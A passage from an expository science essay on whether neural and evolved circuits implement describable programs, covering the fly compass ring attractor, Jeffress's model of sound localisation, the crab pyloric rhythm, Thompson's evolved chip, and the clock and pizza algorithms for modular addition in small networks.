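- some neurons respond to a combination of heading and turning direction, and their outputs are offset to one side
- errors accumulate in darkness
- experience changes the influence of landmarks, but not the influence of the turning signal

### Watching the bump and replacing it

The fly's compass neurons send branches into the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure in the middle of the brain. Each neuron covers one wedge of the doughnut, so an experimenter can watch the whole ring at once. Seelig and Jayaraman did this in 2015 in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*. They held a fly's head still while it walked on a floating ball, surrounded by a screen that turned as the fly turned the ball, and measured the activity of its compass neurons by imaging their calcium.

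The recordings showed a single bump, about 82 degrees wide, that followed the fly's heading. When the screen showed two identical stripes on opposite sides, there was still only one bump, and it usually followed one of the stripes. In darkness the bump followed the fly's turns with growing error, and when the fly stood still the heading sometimes persisted for more than 30 seconds. Earlier experience with a screen that turned unusually fast or slowly had a negligible effect on how far the bump moved in darkness, which fits the prediction that experience doesn't alter the turning signal.

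These results matched the theory closely, but the compass neurons might have been copying a bump from another circuit. Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, tested this by using a laser to create an artificial bump elsewhere on the ring. The original bump disappeared. When they switched the laser off, the artificial bump stayed where it was for several seconds or drifted slowly away. If the compass neurons had only been copying another circuit, the original bump should have returned.

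The slow drift was also evidence against a rival program, a simple winner-take-all network. In that network, every group of neurons suppresses every other, so there would also be only one bump, but it should sometimes vanish and reappear far away.

Kim and colleagues then compared two versions of the ring attractor. In the "global" version, the strength of a connection varies smoothly with the angle between two neurons, all the way round the ring. In the "local" version, neurons excite only their near neighbours, and inhibition is equally strong everywhere. Both explain why there is one bump and why it persists. But in the global version, a narrow input has to be stronger to make the bump jump farther, while in the local version the strength needed doesn't depend on the distance.

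The laser power needed for a 180-degree jump did not differ significantly from that needed for a 90-degree jump. This is only modest evidence for the local version, since a small experiment can easily miss a difference. More persuasively, the input that made the bump jump was weaker than the global version allows and about as strong as the local version predicts. In the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017), Jayaraman called the fly's compass "the clearest, cleanest example that we have of a neural ring attractor".

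### Reading the wiring with the theory in hand

Researchers could also use the theory to work out which anatomical details mattered. Compass neurons carry signals from the ellipsoid body to another structure, the protocerebral bridge, and neurons called P-ENs carry signals back. P-ENs on the left side of the bridge connect to a point slightly clockwise of the wedge their input came from, and those on the right connect to a point slightly counterclockwise of it.

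In *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017) recognised this offset as the one in the 1990s models and listed what else had to be true if P-ENs were the shift neurons. Left and right P-ENs would have to respond to opposite turns. They would also have to carry a bump of their own, so that they responded to heading as well as turning, and have working connections with the compass neurons in both directions.

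The team found evidence for most of this. In ten flies walking in the dark, the difference in activity between the left and right P-ENs correlated with the speed and direction of turning, with an average correlation of 0.65. Blocking the P-ENs' output changed the activity of the compass neurons. Without the theory, a small offset between two sets of branches would have been one of many anatomical details, and researchers might not have designed these experiments around it.

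Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues (2021), in *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, mapped every neuron and connection in the surrounding brain region. They found wiring patterns that probably allow the fly to work out its heading, maintain it through attractor dynamics and combine it with other signals to navigate. *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* had already shown that a simulation could produce a ring attractor from a cruder wiring diagram inferred from light microscopy.

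Artificial networks provide some independent support. *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system* (2019) describes networks that learned to track heading without anyone building a ring into them. They developed compass units, which excite units tuned to similar headings and inhibit units tuned to dissimilar ones, and shift units, whose connections are offset. This suggests that the program is a natural solution to the task, although the researchers could compare the units with the fly's circuit when they sorted them into these classes.

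The theory was also broadly right about the role of landmarks. In *Multimodal cue integration and learning in a neural representation of head direction*, Basnak, Kutschireiter and colleagues (2025) gave flies conflicting cues. Familiar cues influenced the bump more than unfamiliar ones, and flies used the familiar ones to relearn the direction of the unfamiliar ones. A ring attractor with adjustable connections from the senses explained all the results.

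### What the theory had to change

Theorists had generally assumed that a ring attractor needs many neurons. The four-neuron ring above shows why. If each neuron adds 0.45 of its activity to its own input, instead of 0.5, N and E slowly become equal and the heading drifts to northeast. At 0.55, the more active neuron takes over and the heading drifts to north or east. Either way, the ring can remember only four directions. *The head direction circuit of two insect species* reports this kind of behaviour in simulations of the fly and locust compasses, where the bump settled into one of a limited set of positions after the input stopped.

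In *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* (2024), Noorman, Hulse and colleagues looked for signs that the compass in real flies has a limited set of positions. If it does, the bump of activity should drift towards those positions when the fly stops, miss slow turns, and speed up and slow down during faster ones. Seelig and Jayaraman had reported that the bump missed very small or slow turns. But in several of the flies that Noorman and colleagues studied, the bump showed none of these signs.

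They then proved that a ring of just four neurons can hold any direction, if its local excitation has exactly the right strength. A ring of N neurons has N − 3 such strengths. Small rings need more precise tuning, because the margin for error around a given strength grows in proportion to N. Their equations use connections like those of the global version, which Kim and colleagues had argued against, but they saw the same effect with other connection patterns. They don't know whether the fly relies on such precise tuning.

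Other results make very precise tuning look unlikely, or at least show that something must maintain it. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) notes that almost any change to the network destroys an exact ring attractor, although an approximate one can keep the ring's shape. In *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, Yad and Nabila (2026) trained artificial networks with the compass wiring of four flies to hold a heading. The networks' errors were at most 1.6 degrees, but rose to between 10 and 28 degrees when every connection changed by 1%. When the trained settings were moved to another fly's wiring, performance fell to about chance.

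That fragility probably comes from the training method, since networks trained with noise were less fragile, though also less accurate. Yad and Nabila also found that the wiring map is uncertain. Using different software to detect synapses in the same fly changed the measured wiring about 80% as much as switching between the two most similar flies.

The fly's wiring is less regular than the ring in the theory. Skaggs and colleagues had warned that large departures from symmetry would pull the bump towards a few favoured directions. Yad and Nabila cite a possible answer from work published in 2026, which is that the irregular wiring has hidden symmetries. Several unequal neurons can together do the job of one neuron in the ideal ring.

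The turning signal also differed from what the theory predicted. Classical models assume that a turn excites one set of shift neurons and quiets the other by the same amount. For example, a turn might add 3 to one side and subtract 3 from the other. Mei, Lavian and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-ring shifter network computes head direction in zebrafish*, found that in flies both sides become more active as the turn gets faster, as if the turn added 9 to one side and 3 to the other. The difference is 6 in both cases, and only the difference moves the bump, so the proposed program still works.

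Mei and colleagues also found a test to distinguish the model of Skaggs and colleagues from Zhang's. The shift neurons in the first model have to prefer one turning direction, whereas no neuron does in Zhang's original model. They first tried the test on 14 flies, where they already knew the answer from the anatomy. About 80% of the recording sites that the test assigned to each set of shift neurons did belong to that set, compared with 25% expected by chance.

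They then applied the test to zebrafish, whose compass looks like a single ring and therefore seemed to fit Zhang's model. Recordings from 27 fish showed about equal numbers of neurons that prefer left turns and neurons that prefer right turns. The zebrafish seems to have three rings mixed together in one place, which an anatomist could easily mistake for one. The fish's full wiring is still unknown, so this conclusion is based only on the neurons' activity.

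Researchers are still working out where the fly's turning signal comes from. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, published in June 2026, traces a strong route to the neurons that carry this signal. The route starts at a neuron that ascends from the nerve cord to the brain. Skaggs and colleagues had used the vestibular system as the source of their turning signal, but they allowed for other sources, including copies of the commands that the brain sends to the muscles.

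The ring attractor theory may also have limited what researchers looked for. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (2021) notes that the fly's circuit might help track position as well as heading, in which case a one-dimensional ring would be an incomplete description. Experiments that only measure how the bump relates to the fly's heading would be unlikely to reveal this.

### Locating a sound from its arrival times

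The second theory is much older. A sound from one side reaches the nearer ear first, and animals can use the difference in arrival time to tell where it came from. Suppose a listener's ears are 20 centimetres apart and a sound comes from 30 degrees to the right. If we ignore how sound bends around the head, the sound travels 20 × sin 30° = 10 centimetres farther to reach the left ear. At 343 metres per second, that takes about 290 microseconds (millionths of a second). People can detect differences of a few tens of microseconds.

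In 1948, Lloyd Jeffress proposed a circuit that could measure such differences. *Microseconds Matter* describes its two components, delay lines and coincidence detectors. The delay lines are nerve fibres of different lengths, and a signal takes longer to travel along a longer fibre. They lead to a row of coincidence detectors, neurons that respond most strongly when signals from the two ears arrive together. The sound in the example most excites the detector whose line from the right ear takes 290 microseconds longer than its line from the left. A sound from straight ahead most excites the detector whose two lines are equally long. The brain can therefore locate a sound by which detector is most active.

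A neuron's best delay is the arrival-time difference it responds to most. Jeffress's scheme implies that the best delays cover the range that the animal's head can produce. *The Neural Code for Auditory Space Depends on Sound Frequency* notes that most versions of the scheme centre the best delays on zero, to explain why people locate sounds in front of them most accurately.

Two kinds of evidence supported the scheme. According to *A hemispheric two-channel code accounts for binaural unmasking in humans*, models that compare the two ears' signals at every possible delay, as Jeffress's detectors would, correctly predicted various results from human listening tests. Carr and Konishi found the predicted delay lines in the brainstem of the barn owl, which is exceptionally good at locating sounds.

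### The recordings that didn't fit

Researchers have not found such delay lines in mammals. Recordings from guinea pigs by McAlpine and colleagues, and from gerbils by Brand and colleagues, were also hard to reconcile with the scheme. *Extraction of Inter-Aural Time Differences Using a Spiking Neuron Network Model* explains that the neurons responded to a wide range of delays, and that most had best delays at or beyond the edge of the animal's natural range.

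In each half of the brain, the best delays clustered around one eighth of a sound wave's cycle. A 500-hertz tone has a cycle of 2,000 microseconds, so the typical best delay would be 250 microseconds. If a small mammal's ears were 4 centimetres apart, a sound in the open would reach one ear at most about 117 microseconds before the other. On Jeffress's scheme, a neuron tuned to 250 microseconds would represent a position that no sound could come from.

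These neurons make more sense if the brain compares the overall activity of two broadly tuned populations, one that prefers sounds from the left and one that prefers sounds from the right. As a simple illustration, suppose a neuron's response to an arrival-time difference d is:

Response = 50 + 50 × cos(360° × (d − best delay) / cycle)

The table shows what happens when a 500-hertz sound moves from straight ahead to slightly right, so that it reaches the right ear 50 microseconds early:

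| Best delay (microseconds) | Response at d = 0 | Response at d = 50 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99.4 | −0.6 |
| 250 (right ear first) | 85.4 | 90.5 | +5.1 |
| 250 (left ear first) | 85.4 | 79.4 | −6.0 |

The response of the neuron tuned to straight ahead barely changes with the movement, because its curve is nearly flat around its peak. The other two neurons are on the steep parts of their curves, so the difference between their responses changes from 0 to about 11. A best delay outside the natural range is therefore useful because it puts the steepest part of the curve within that range. A Jeffress array would also contain neurons with steep slopes near zero, but a brain that looked only for the most active detector would not use the information in their responses.

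In 2022, *A hemispheric two-channel code accounts for binaural unmasking in humans* used the two-channel account to explain why people hear a faint sound in noise more easily when the sound and the noise differ between the ears. Listening tests had been among the main reasons to believe in Jeffress's scheme, but they can't favour it over the two-channel account when both predict the same results.

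### In defence of Jeffress

Jeffress was right that the neurons that compare arrival times in mammals act as coincidence detectors with excitatory inputs from both ears. Researchers disagree about what sets these neurons' best delays and how the rest of the brain reads their activity.

*Microseconds Matter* argues that a Jeffress-like arrangement is efficient for neurons tuned to higher frequencies in animals whose heads produce a large range of delays. The formula above shows why frequency matters. At 5,000 hertz, which barn owls can use, a cycle lasts 200 microseconds, so the same shift of 50 microseconds cuts the response of the detector tuned to straight ahead from 100 to 50. A peak that sharp makes it easier to tell where the sound is. *The Neural Code for Auditory Space Depends on Sound Frequency* likewise argues that the best code depends on frequency and head size, although people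 commonly assume Jeffress's scheme applies at all frequencies.

On this view, the findings in the owl and the guinea pig are compatible, because the two animals have different heads and hearing and so solve the same problem with different programs. It is harder to say which program humans use, because their heads are much larger than a guinea pig's but they also use low frequencies to locate sounds.

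### Why the ring attractor was the better guide

Both theories were specific enough to test. Jeffress's theory specified the fibres, the detectors and the order in which they should lie, so recordings from mammals could contradict it. The ring attractor theory specified the shift neurons and the offset in their connections. The main difference seems to be how researchers tested them.

Before anyone recorded from the fly's compass, there were already several close alternatives to the ring attractor, including winner-take-all networks, Zhang's single ring, and the global and local versions. Kim and colleagues chose experiments for which some of these models predicted different results, as others had done for the fly's motion detectors, and they could change the circuit's activity directly. By contrast, much of the support for Jeffress's scheme for locating sounds in humans came for decades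 from listening tests, which measure what the circuit does, and several programs can fit their results.

The fly's anatomy also made the search easier than expected. Skaggs and colleagues drew their cells in a circle only for clarity, and said that the real cells weren't arranged that way in the rat. The fly's cells are arranged in a circle, so researchers could see the bump directly. The search can be much harder when the rings lie on top of one another, as they do in zebrafish.

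*A common periodic representation of interaural time differences in mammalian cortex* says that Jeffress's scheme strongly influenced seventy years of research into how the brain represents arrival-time differences. A researcher who applies the scheme to mammals will look for delay lines, measure each neuron's peak and expect the peaks to form a map. They can easily dismiss the slopes of the tuning curves, which matter most in the two-channel account, as imprecision. The discovery in owls made this approach look safer than it was, because it showed that the program exists in a brain, though not in a mammal's.

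Still, Jeffress's scheme gave researchers a reason to measure best delays, and those measurements exposed the problem with it. Favouring the scheme probably left the mammalian data without a serious rival explanation for longer than necessary, but it is hard to know how quickly researchers would have found one without the scheme to argue against.

The ring attractor now carries a similar risk. Theorists proposed it for rats, but the most detailed evidence comes from flies. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* reports strong evidence that the activity of rodent head-direction cells forms a ring, as the theory predicts, and the zebrafish results suggest that distantly related species have arrived at the same solution. But researchers haven't yet measured the connections between the rodent cells, so they can't check for the offset used to identify the shift neurons in the fly.

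## The crab's stomach rhythm and an evolved chip: a known job without a tidy program

The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. It has only about 30 large neurons, and their connections are established, according to Brandeis University, where Eve Marder's laboratory studies the ganglion. The crab *Cancer borealis* has 26 of these neurons. According to *Feeding state-specific hormonal tuning of neural circuit modulation*, 22 of them take part in one or both of two rhythms: the gastric mill rhythm, which chews food, and the pyloric rhythm, which moves the chewed food along.

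The pyloric rhythm's job is simple. *Activation of high and low affinity dopamine receptors generates a closed loop* describes how muscles around the pylorus, the far end of the stomach, contract in a fixed order again and again to filter the food. Three kinds of neuron, called PD, LP and PY, drive these muscles with bursts of firing. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) give average timings from 99 lobsters, in which a full cycle took about 1.51 seconds:

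| Neurons | Burst starts (seconds into cycle) | Burst lasts (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| PD | 0 | 0.58 |
| LP | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| PY | 1.14 | 0.53 |

### How the rhythm arises

A pacemaker neuron, AB, bursts without needing input. Electrical junctions link it to the two PD neurons, so all three burst together as a pacemaker group. Their burst inhibits LP and PY, which fall silent. *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality* explains that LP and PY then fire because they rebound from the inhibition. LP rebounds first, partly because the pacemaker group inhibits LP mainly through a fast synapse and PY mainly through a slow one, whose effect lasts longer.

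This outline is short enough to count as a program, but it doesn't explain why AB bursts, what sets the length of each burst, or how much each connection matters. The answers depend on many ion currents in each neuron, which switch on and off at different voltages and speeds.

Reyes, Huerta and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic noise reveals the stability of a neuronal network*, write that the origin of the rhythm is "still not rigorously understood". They studied the synapse from LP to PD, the only chemical synapse that carries signals from the rest of the circuit back to the pacemaker group. Earlier work had suggested that it stabilises the rhythm. In 11 lobsters, they injected current to cancel the synapse's effect to varying degrees, and found no significant change in the rhythm's stability. They suspect that other synapses make up for the loss, and that this one adjusts the relative timing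 of LP and PD. The wiring diagram alone doesn't show that the basic rhythm can continue without this synapse.

### Twenty million versions of one circuit

Prinz and colleagues asked how precisely a circuit like this has to be tuned. They simulated a simplified version with three neurons: one for AB and PD together, one for LP and one for PY. They had five versions of the first neuron, five of the second and six of the third, each with a different mix of ion currents. Seven synapses connected the neurons. Four could take any of five strengths and three any of six, from no connection to one strong enough to hold the receiving neuron near a fixed voltage. The number of possible circuits was therefore:

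5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000

They simulated all of them, which took several months. The neurons burst in the right order in 4,047,375 circuits (20%). A stricter test required 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, to fall within the ranges the researchers had measured in real lobsters, and 452,516 circuits (2.2% of the total) passed.

The circuits that passed had very different parameters. All 150 combinations of neurons could produce a realistic rhythm, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, was weak in 99.9% of the realistic circuits, as it is in real animals. Even among circuits whose rhythms matched one another to within about 10% on every feature, most synapses covered the full range.

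The 452,516 circuits found in the simulations carry out the same main steps in different ways, so they aren't 452,516 different programs. The steps were the same from the start because Prinz and colleagues had selected pacemakers that burst by themselves, and versions of LP and PY that rebound from inhibition, with LP rebounding faster. In the XOR network, by contrast, many explanations fitted a single network. A nearly perfect match to the rhythm still leaves most of the strengths undetermined, a problem OpenWorm also met in simulating the roundworm.

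It also shows why averaging can mislead. Suppose a neuron works properly only when the strengths of two currents multiply to 12. One crab has strengths of 2 and 6, and another has 6 and 2. The averages are 4 and 4, which multiply to 16, so a model built from them would fail even though both crabs are healthy. *Modeling the Influence of Ion Channels on Neuron Dynamics in Drosophila* cites a similar warning from Marder, who recommends measuring as many components as possible in the same individual.

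### Differences between real animals

A model can work with many settings even if evolution and development keep real animals close to one of them. Nowotny and Rabinovich's *Models Wagging the Dog* therefore questioned whether a database of models can show how much real circuits vary. Answering that question requires measurements from animals.

*Inter-Animal Variability in Activity Phase Is Constrained by Synaptic Dynamics* reports that the strengths of ion currents in the same identified neuron vary widely from crab to crab. Other researchers found two- to four-fold differences in the amount of messenger RNA for one ion channel, which indicates how actively a cell is making that channel. *Correlations in Ion Channel mRNA in Rhythmically Active Neurons* notes that two PD neurons from one animal resemble each other more than PD neurons from different animals do. Measurement error alone shouldn't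 produce this pattern, so it probably can't explain all of the variation.

The rhythm itself varies less. Gorur-Shandilya, Cronin and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, compared 346 crabs under normal laboratory conditions. The features they measured, such as cycle length and the share of the cycle each neuron spends firing, typically varied by about 10%.

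Neuromodulators are chemicals that can change the strengths of currents and synapses, and can even make a neuron switch from one rhythm to the other. Some reach the ganglion through the blood as hormones, and neurons elsewhere in the nervous system release others into it. The same wiring therefore supports several working circuits, and a researcher has to know which chemicals are present to know which circuit is running.

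Neuromodulators also seem to help keep the rhythm similar across animals. *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* found that applying several of them together at moderate concentrations made different crabs' rhythms more similar. The rhythm often becomes irregular when researchers cut the nerve that delivers neuromodulators to the ganglion. But *Oscillatory network spontaneously recovers both activity and robustness after prolonged removal* reports that the circuit can later recover without neuromodulators, so its settings can apparently change during an animal's life.

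### How stress exposes the differences

Circuits that behave alike in normal conditions can fail in different ways. Gorur-Shandilya and colleagues collected recordings from 426 crabs, many of which had experienced changes in temperature or acidity or had lost their neuromodulators. They cut the recordings into 94,844 pieces of 20 seconds each and used software to place similar firing patterns near one another on a map. The regular rhythm, which made up 57% of the pieces, occupied one continuous region. The rest fell into many states. In some, LP skipped cycles or stopped firing while PD continued, and in others both neurons fired irregularly.

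Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024), in *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*, warmed crab ganglia from 11°C until the rhythm broke down, at normal acidity and at two extremes. The rhythms in the three groups differed only slightly until they were close to failure, but they failed at a lower temperature at either extreme than at normal acidity. Someone who recorded only the rhythm at moderate temperatures would have had little warning of this.

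Removing a component can also reveal differences between animals. *Ih block reveals separation of timescales in pyloric rhythm response* describes experiments that blocked one ion current while the temperature changed. The effect varied substantially from crab to crab, probably because some crabs' circuits rely on that current more than others do.

This explanation is easier to test in models, where researchers know every setting. Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic*, built 100 models with similar rhythms but very different settings, then changed the settings at random. Some models tolerated much larger changes than others. All 100 were more sensitive to changes in the neurons' own currents than to changes in the synapses, so even a perfect map of every synapse and its strength would leave out the settings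 that most affect their rhythms.

### A chip that nobody designed

Engineers have met a similar problem in a circuit that evolved on a computer chip. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, wanted a circuit to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone. The chip was a grid of cells, and a computer could set each cell's logic function and connections. Thompson used a corner of 100 cells and provided no clock, which would have made the task easy. Without one, cells that respond within a few nanoseconds had to distinguish tones that repeat every 1,000,000 or 100,000 nanoseconds.

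The computer began with 50 random designs. It loaded each onto the real chip, played the two tones, and scored the design by how much its average output differed between the tones. It then made each new generation by combining and randomly altering designs, choosing the higher-scoring ones more often as parents. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked without visible errors.

Thompson held the outputs of cells at constant values to find which cells the circuit needed to work. It needed only 32, and some of these had no connection through which they could affect the circuit's output. The output of one cell wasn't connected to anything, yet holding it constant severely damaged performance. Thompson suggested that such cells might affect their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields, which a logic diagram doesn't show.

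The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked across the 10-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but began to make errors outside that range. When Thompson moved the design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another design from the final generation worked almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

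### What engineers could explain

Further experiments explained much of the circuit's behaviour. Its output changes only immediately after the input falls from high to low, so the circuit must be responding to how long the input was high, which is about 500 microseconds for the low tone and 50 for the high tone. When the input falls, one part of the circuit starts to oscillate in a way that depends on the pulse's length, and the other parts turn this oscillation into a steady output. The engineers could simulate these later steps. The unconnected cells lie on or beside the path of signals whose timing is critical, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with those cells.

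But the engineers couldn't work out how the circuit measures the pulse. The circuit settles into a fixed state within 20 nanoseconds of the pulse's start, and they detected no activity from then until the pulse ended. They guessed that an electrical charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere the chip's designers never intended to store one. Neither a full simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour.

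The circuit therefore has a fairly simple program. It measures the pulse, turns its length into an oscillation, then settles on an output and holds it. The engineers knew the chip had to measure the pulse, but not how it does so. Searching the logic diagram for standard parts from a library, as engineers do with ordinary chips, would not have found a timer, because the logic gates don't contain one.

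*Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* uses this circuit to suggest that brains may do some things in ways that we can't, in practice, understand. Byrnes says that Thompson's 1996 paper didn't try to explain the circuit, and guesses that a good physicist could get at least a vague idea of its most important aspects. The paper did begin the analysis, and the later experiments produced more than a vague idea. The example supports a weaker claim, that one essential step can stay hidden even in a circuit of a few dozen components.

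### Rewriting the function

Byrnes argues that someone can understand and rewrite a circuit's useful function without understanding its mechanism, and says that one line of Python could replace the crab's rhythm. The lobster timings make this easy to check. If t is the time in seconds, and "mod" means the remainder after division, three rules reproduce the average rhythm:

PD fires when t mod 1.51 < 0.58

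LP fires when (t − 0.80) mod 1.51 < 0.40

PY fires when (t − 1.14) mod 1.51 < 0.53

The evolved chip is just as easy to replace. An engineer can build a circuit with a clock that times each high pulse and turns the output on if the pulse lasted less than, say, 150 microseconds. So Byrnes is right about both cases if the aim is to build something that does the same job under ordinary conditions.

The rules don't cover other conditions, however. The crab's rhythm normally speeds up as the animal gets warmer, but a program following these rules would keep the same pace. A programmer could add temperature, and then hormones and feeding, but only after someone had studied how the rhythm responds to each. The full function is therefore harder to state than the ordinary rhythm. Byrnes partly allows for this by limiting the claim to a particular identifiable set of behaviours, and doesn't expect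 anyone to work out every way in which a nervous system helps an animal survive.

The rules also can't predict what damage will do. They don't include ion currents or synapses, so two crabs could fit the same rules but respond differently to a drug. *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility* reports this kind of result for injury in another circuit, where synaptic differences that had no visible effect before the injury determined which animals lost a behaviour. To predict or repair such a failure, a researcher needs to know something about the individual animal's mechanism.

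A partial explanation may be enough, depending on the question. The engineers wanted to know whether the evolved chip might work for months and then suddenly fail. They couldn't explain its timer, but they knew that every high pulse returns the logic to the same fixed state. Small errors were therefore very unlikely to build up, so the engineers could largely rule out that kind of failure. But they couldn't have predicted from this how well the design would work on a new chip, because that depends on the physical effect they hadn't identified.

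Researchers may also be able to predict an individual circuit's behaviour by training a model on recordings from it. Burghi, Schapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative prediction of intracellular dynamics and synaptic currents*, connected two crab neurons with artificial synapses, so they knew the true current through each synapse. They trained a model that included a small artificial network on the neurons' voltages and the test currents they had injected. The model then predicted the synaptic currents, which were not in its training data. Its predictions improved when the researchers built in more of what biologists know about neurons. Training was fast enough to finish during an experiment, so researchers could fit a separate model to each animal instead of relying on an average across animals. But the artificial network stands in for the neurons' many ion currents without identifying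 them, so the model alone can't show what would happen if a drug blocked one.

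## Modular addition: one small network, several programs proposed

The crab's stomach rhythm and the evolved chip do simple jobs in ways that are hard to describe. Small networks that learn modular addition look easier to describe, since short formulas fit their activity closely. But several teams have studied nearly identical networks and proposed different programs.

Modular addition wraps round at a fixed number, the modulus, as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 7, 3 + 5 is 1, because 8 is 1 more than 7. Researchers usually choose a prime modulus such as 59 or 113. The network receives the two numbers, a and b, as arbitrary labels, so nothing in the input shows that 4 comes after 3. It scores every possible answer, c, and outputs the highest-scoring one.

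### From a repeating pattern to a program

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. The network quickly memorised the training sums but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the remaining sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

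The paper credits Tom Lieberum with finding the first clue, that activity inside the network rose and fell in regular waves as an input number increased. The Fourier transform splits such a pattern into waves of different frequencies. A modulus of 113 allows 56 frequencies, but the network's embedding, the list of values it stores for each number, contained only six at much strength. The later layers mainly used five.

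A sine wave and a cosine wave of the same frequency together place each number at a point on a circle. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, and a sum that passes the modulus wraps round automatically. Textbook trigonometry has formulas for adding angles, and these suggested a program. Let p be the modulus, k a frequency and w = 2πk/p, where 2π is a full turn. The program is:

1. Look up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
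2. Multiply and add these values to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. For each possible answer c, use the results to compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is right and less than 1 otherwise.
4. Add up these scores over several frequencies.

### The program worked by hand

Take a modulus of 7, with a = 3 and b = 5. At frequency 1, each number is a seventh of a turn (about 51.4 degrees) further round the circle than the last, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 5 is at 257.1. Step 2 gives:

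cos(w(a + b)) = (−0.90 × −0.22) − (0.43 × −0.97) ≈ 0.62

sin(w(a + b)) = (0.43 × −0.22) + (−0.90 × −0.97) ≈ 0.78

The point with this cosine and sine is at 51.4 degrees, which is the position of 1, the right answer. The table shows the scores from steps 3 and 4, using all three frequencies that a modulus of 7 allows:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
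| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

Any single frequency would pick the right answer, but with a modulus of 113 the margin would be tiny, because the closest wrong answers would score 0.998 and the right answer would score 1. Using several frequencies widens the margin, because a wrong answer that scores well on one usually scores badly on another.

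### How well the evidence supported it

Nanda and colleagues tested the program in several ways. If the program is right, the weights that turn the hidden units' activity into scores should consist of a sine wave and a cosine wave for each of the five frequencies. These ten waves reproduced the weights with an error of less than 0.55%. The formula in step 3, with a suitable weight for each frequency, explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network clearly worse, while removing everything else cut its error by 70%.

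Knowing the program also helped them explain grokking. They measured how much the network relied on the five frequencies throughout training. The circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data. Accuracy on new sums jumped only afterwards, as the network lost the weights it had used for memorising, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of this gradual change.

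The researchers don't seem to have chosen this program from a list. In a later review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the online post that preceded the paper, Nanda describes the algorithm as unexpected. But they needed to know some mathematics. Without Fourier analysis, they might have seen the waves and not known what to do next, and without the formulas for adding angles, they might have stopped at a list of frequencies. Nanda also says that the small network and clean task made the work unusually easy, and that some details remained unexplained.

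The tests are strong evidence that the network uses these waves, but weaker evidence about how it combines them, because the paper did not compare the program with an alternative that used the same waves. Researchers have since proposed similar trigonometric programs for addition in language models.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a rival program in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They called the first program the "clock" and noticed that its second step requires the network to multiply one input's values by the other's. A transformer can do this with attention, which multiplies information from one position by a weight that depends on the others. So they trained a network with a modulus of 59 and kept its attention constant, which should make the clock much harder to run. The network still learned the task perfectly, and its embeddings still formed circles.

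The clock makes two predictions that they could check. Since it multiplies the inputs together, a small change to a's embedding should generally affect a score differently from the same change to b's. Gradient symmetricity measures how similar the two effects are, with 1 meaning that they always point the same way. The clock's score for the right answer also shouldn't depend on how far apart a and b are. Distance irrelevance measures this, and is near 0 when the distance largely determines the score. A standard network roughly fitted both predictions, but the one with constant attention fitted neither:

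| Measurement | Clock predicts | Standard attention | Constant attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | Well below 1 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Distance irrelevance | High | 0.85 | 0.17 |

Zhong and colleagues then worked out a program that would explain the second network, and called it the "pizza". It averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles, so it works with points inside the circle. In the example with a modulus of 7, the point halfway between 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4. Doubling the angle of 4 gives the angle of 8, which is also the angle of 1. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on the same line through the centre, so a network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

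A network can double the angle approximately without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for any angle t. The vertical bars mean that any minus sign is dropped, which two ordinary hidden units can do together. For the midpoint of 3 and 5, the approximation gives 0.47, while the exact value is 0.62. The two programs' scores are approximately:

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

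Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

They differ only in the first factor of the pizza score, which is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. All four of these sums have the answer 1, but their scores for that answer at frequency 1 differ:

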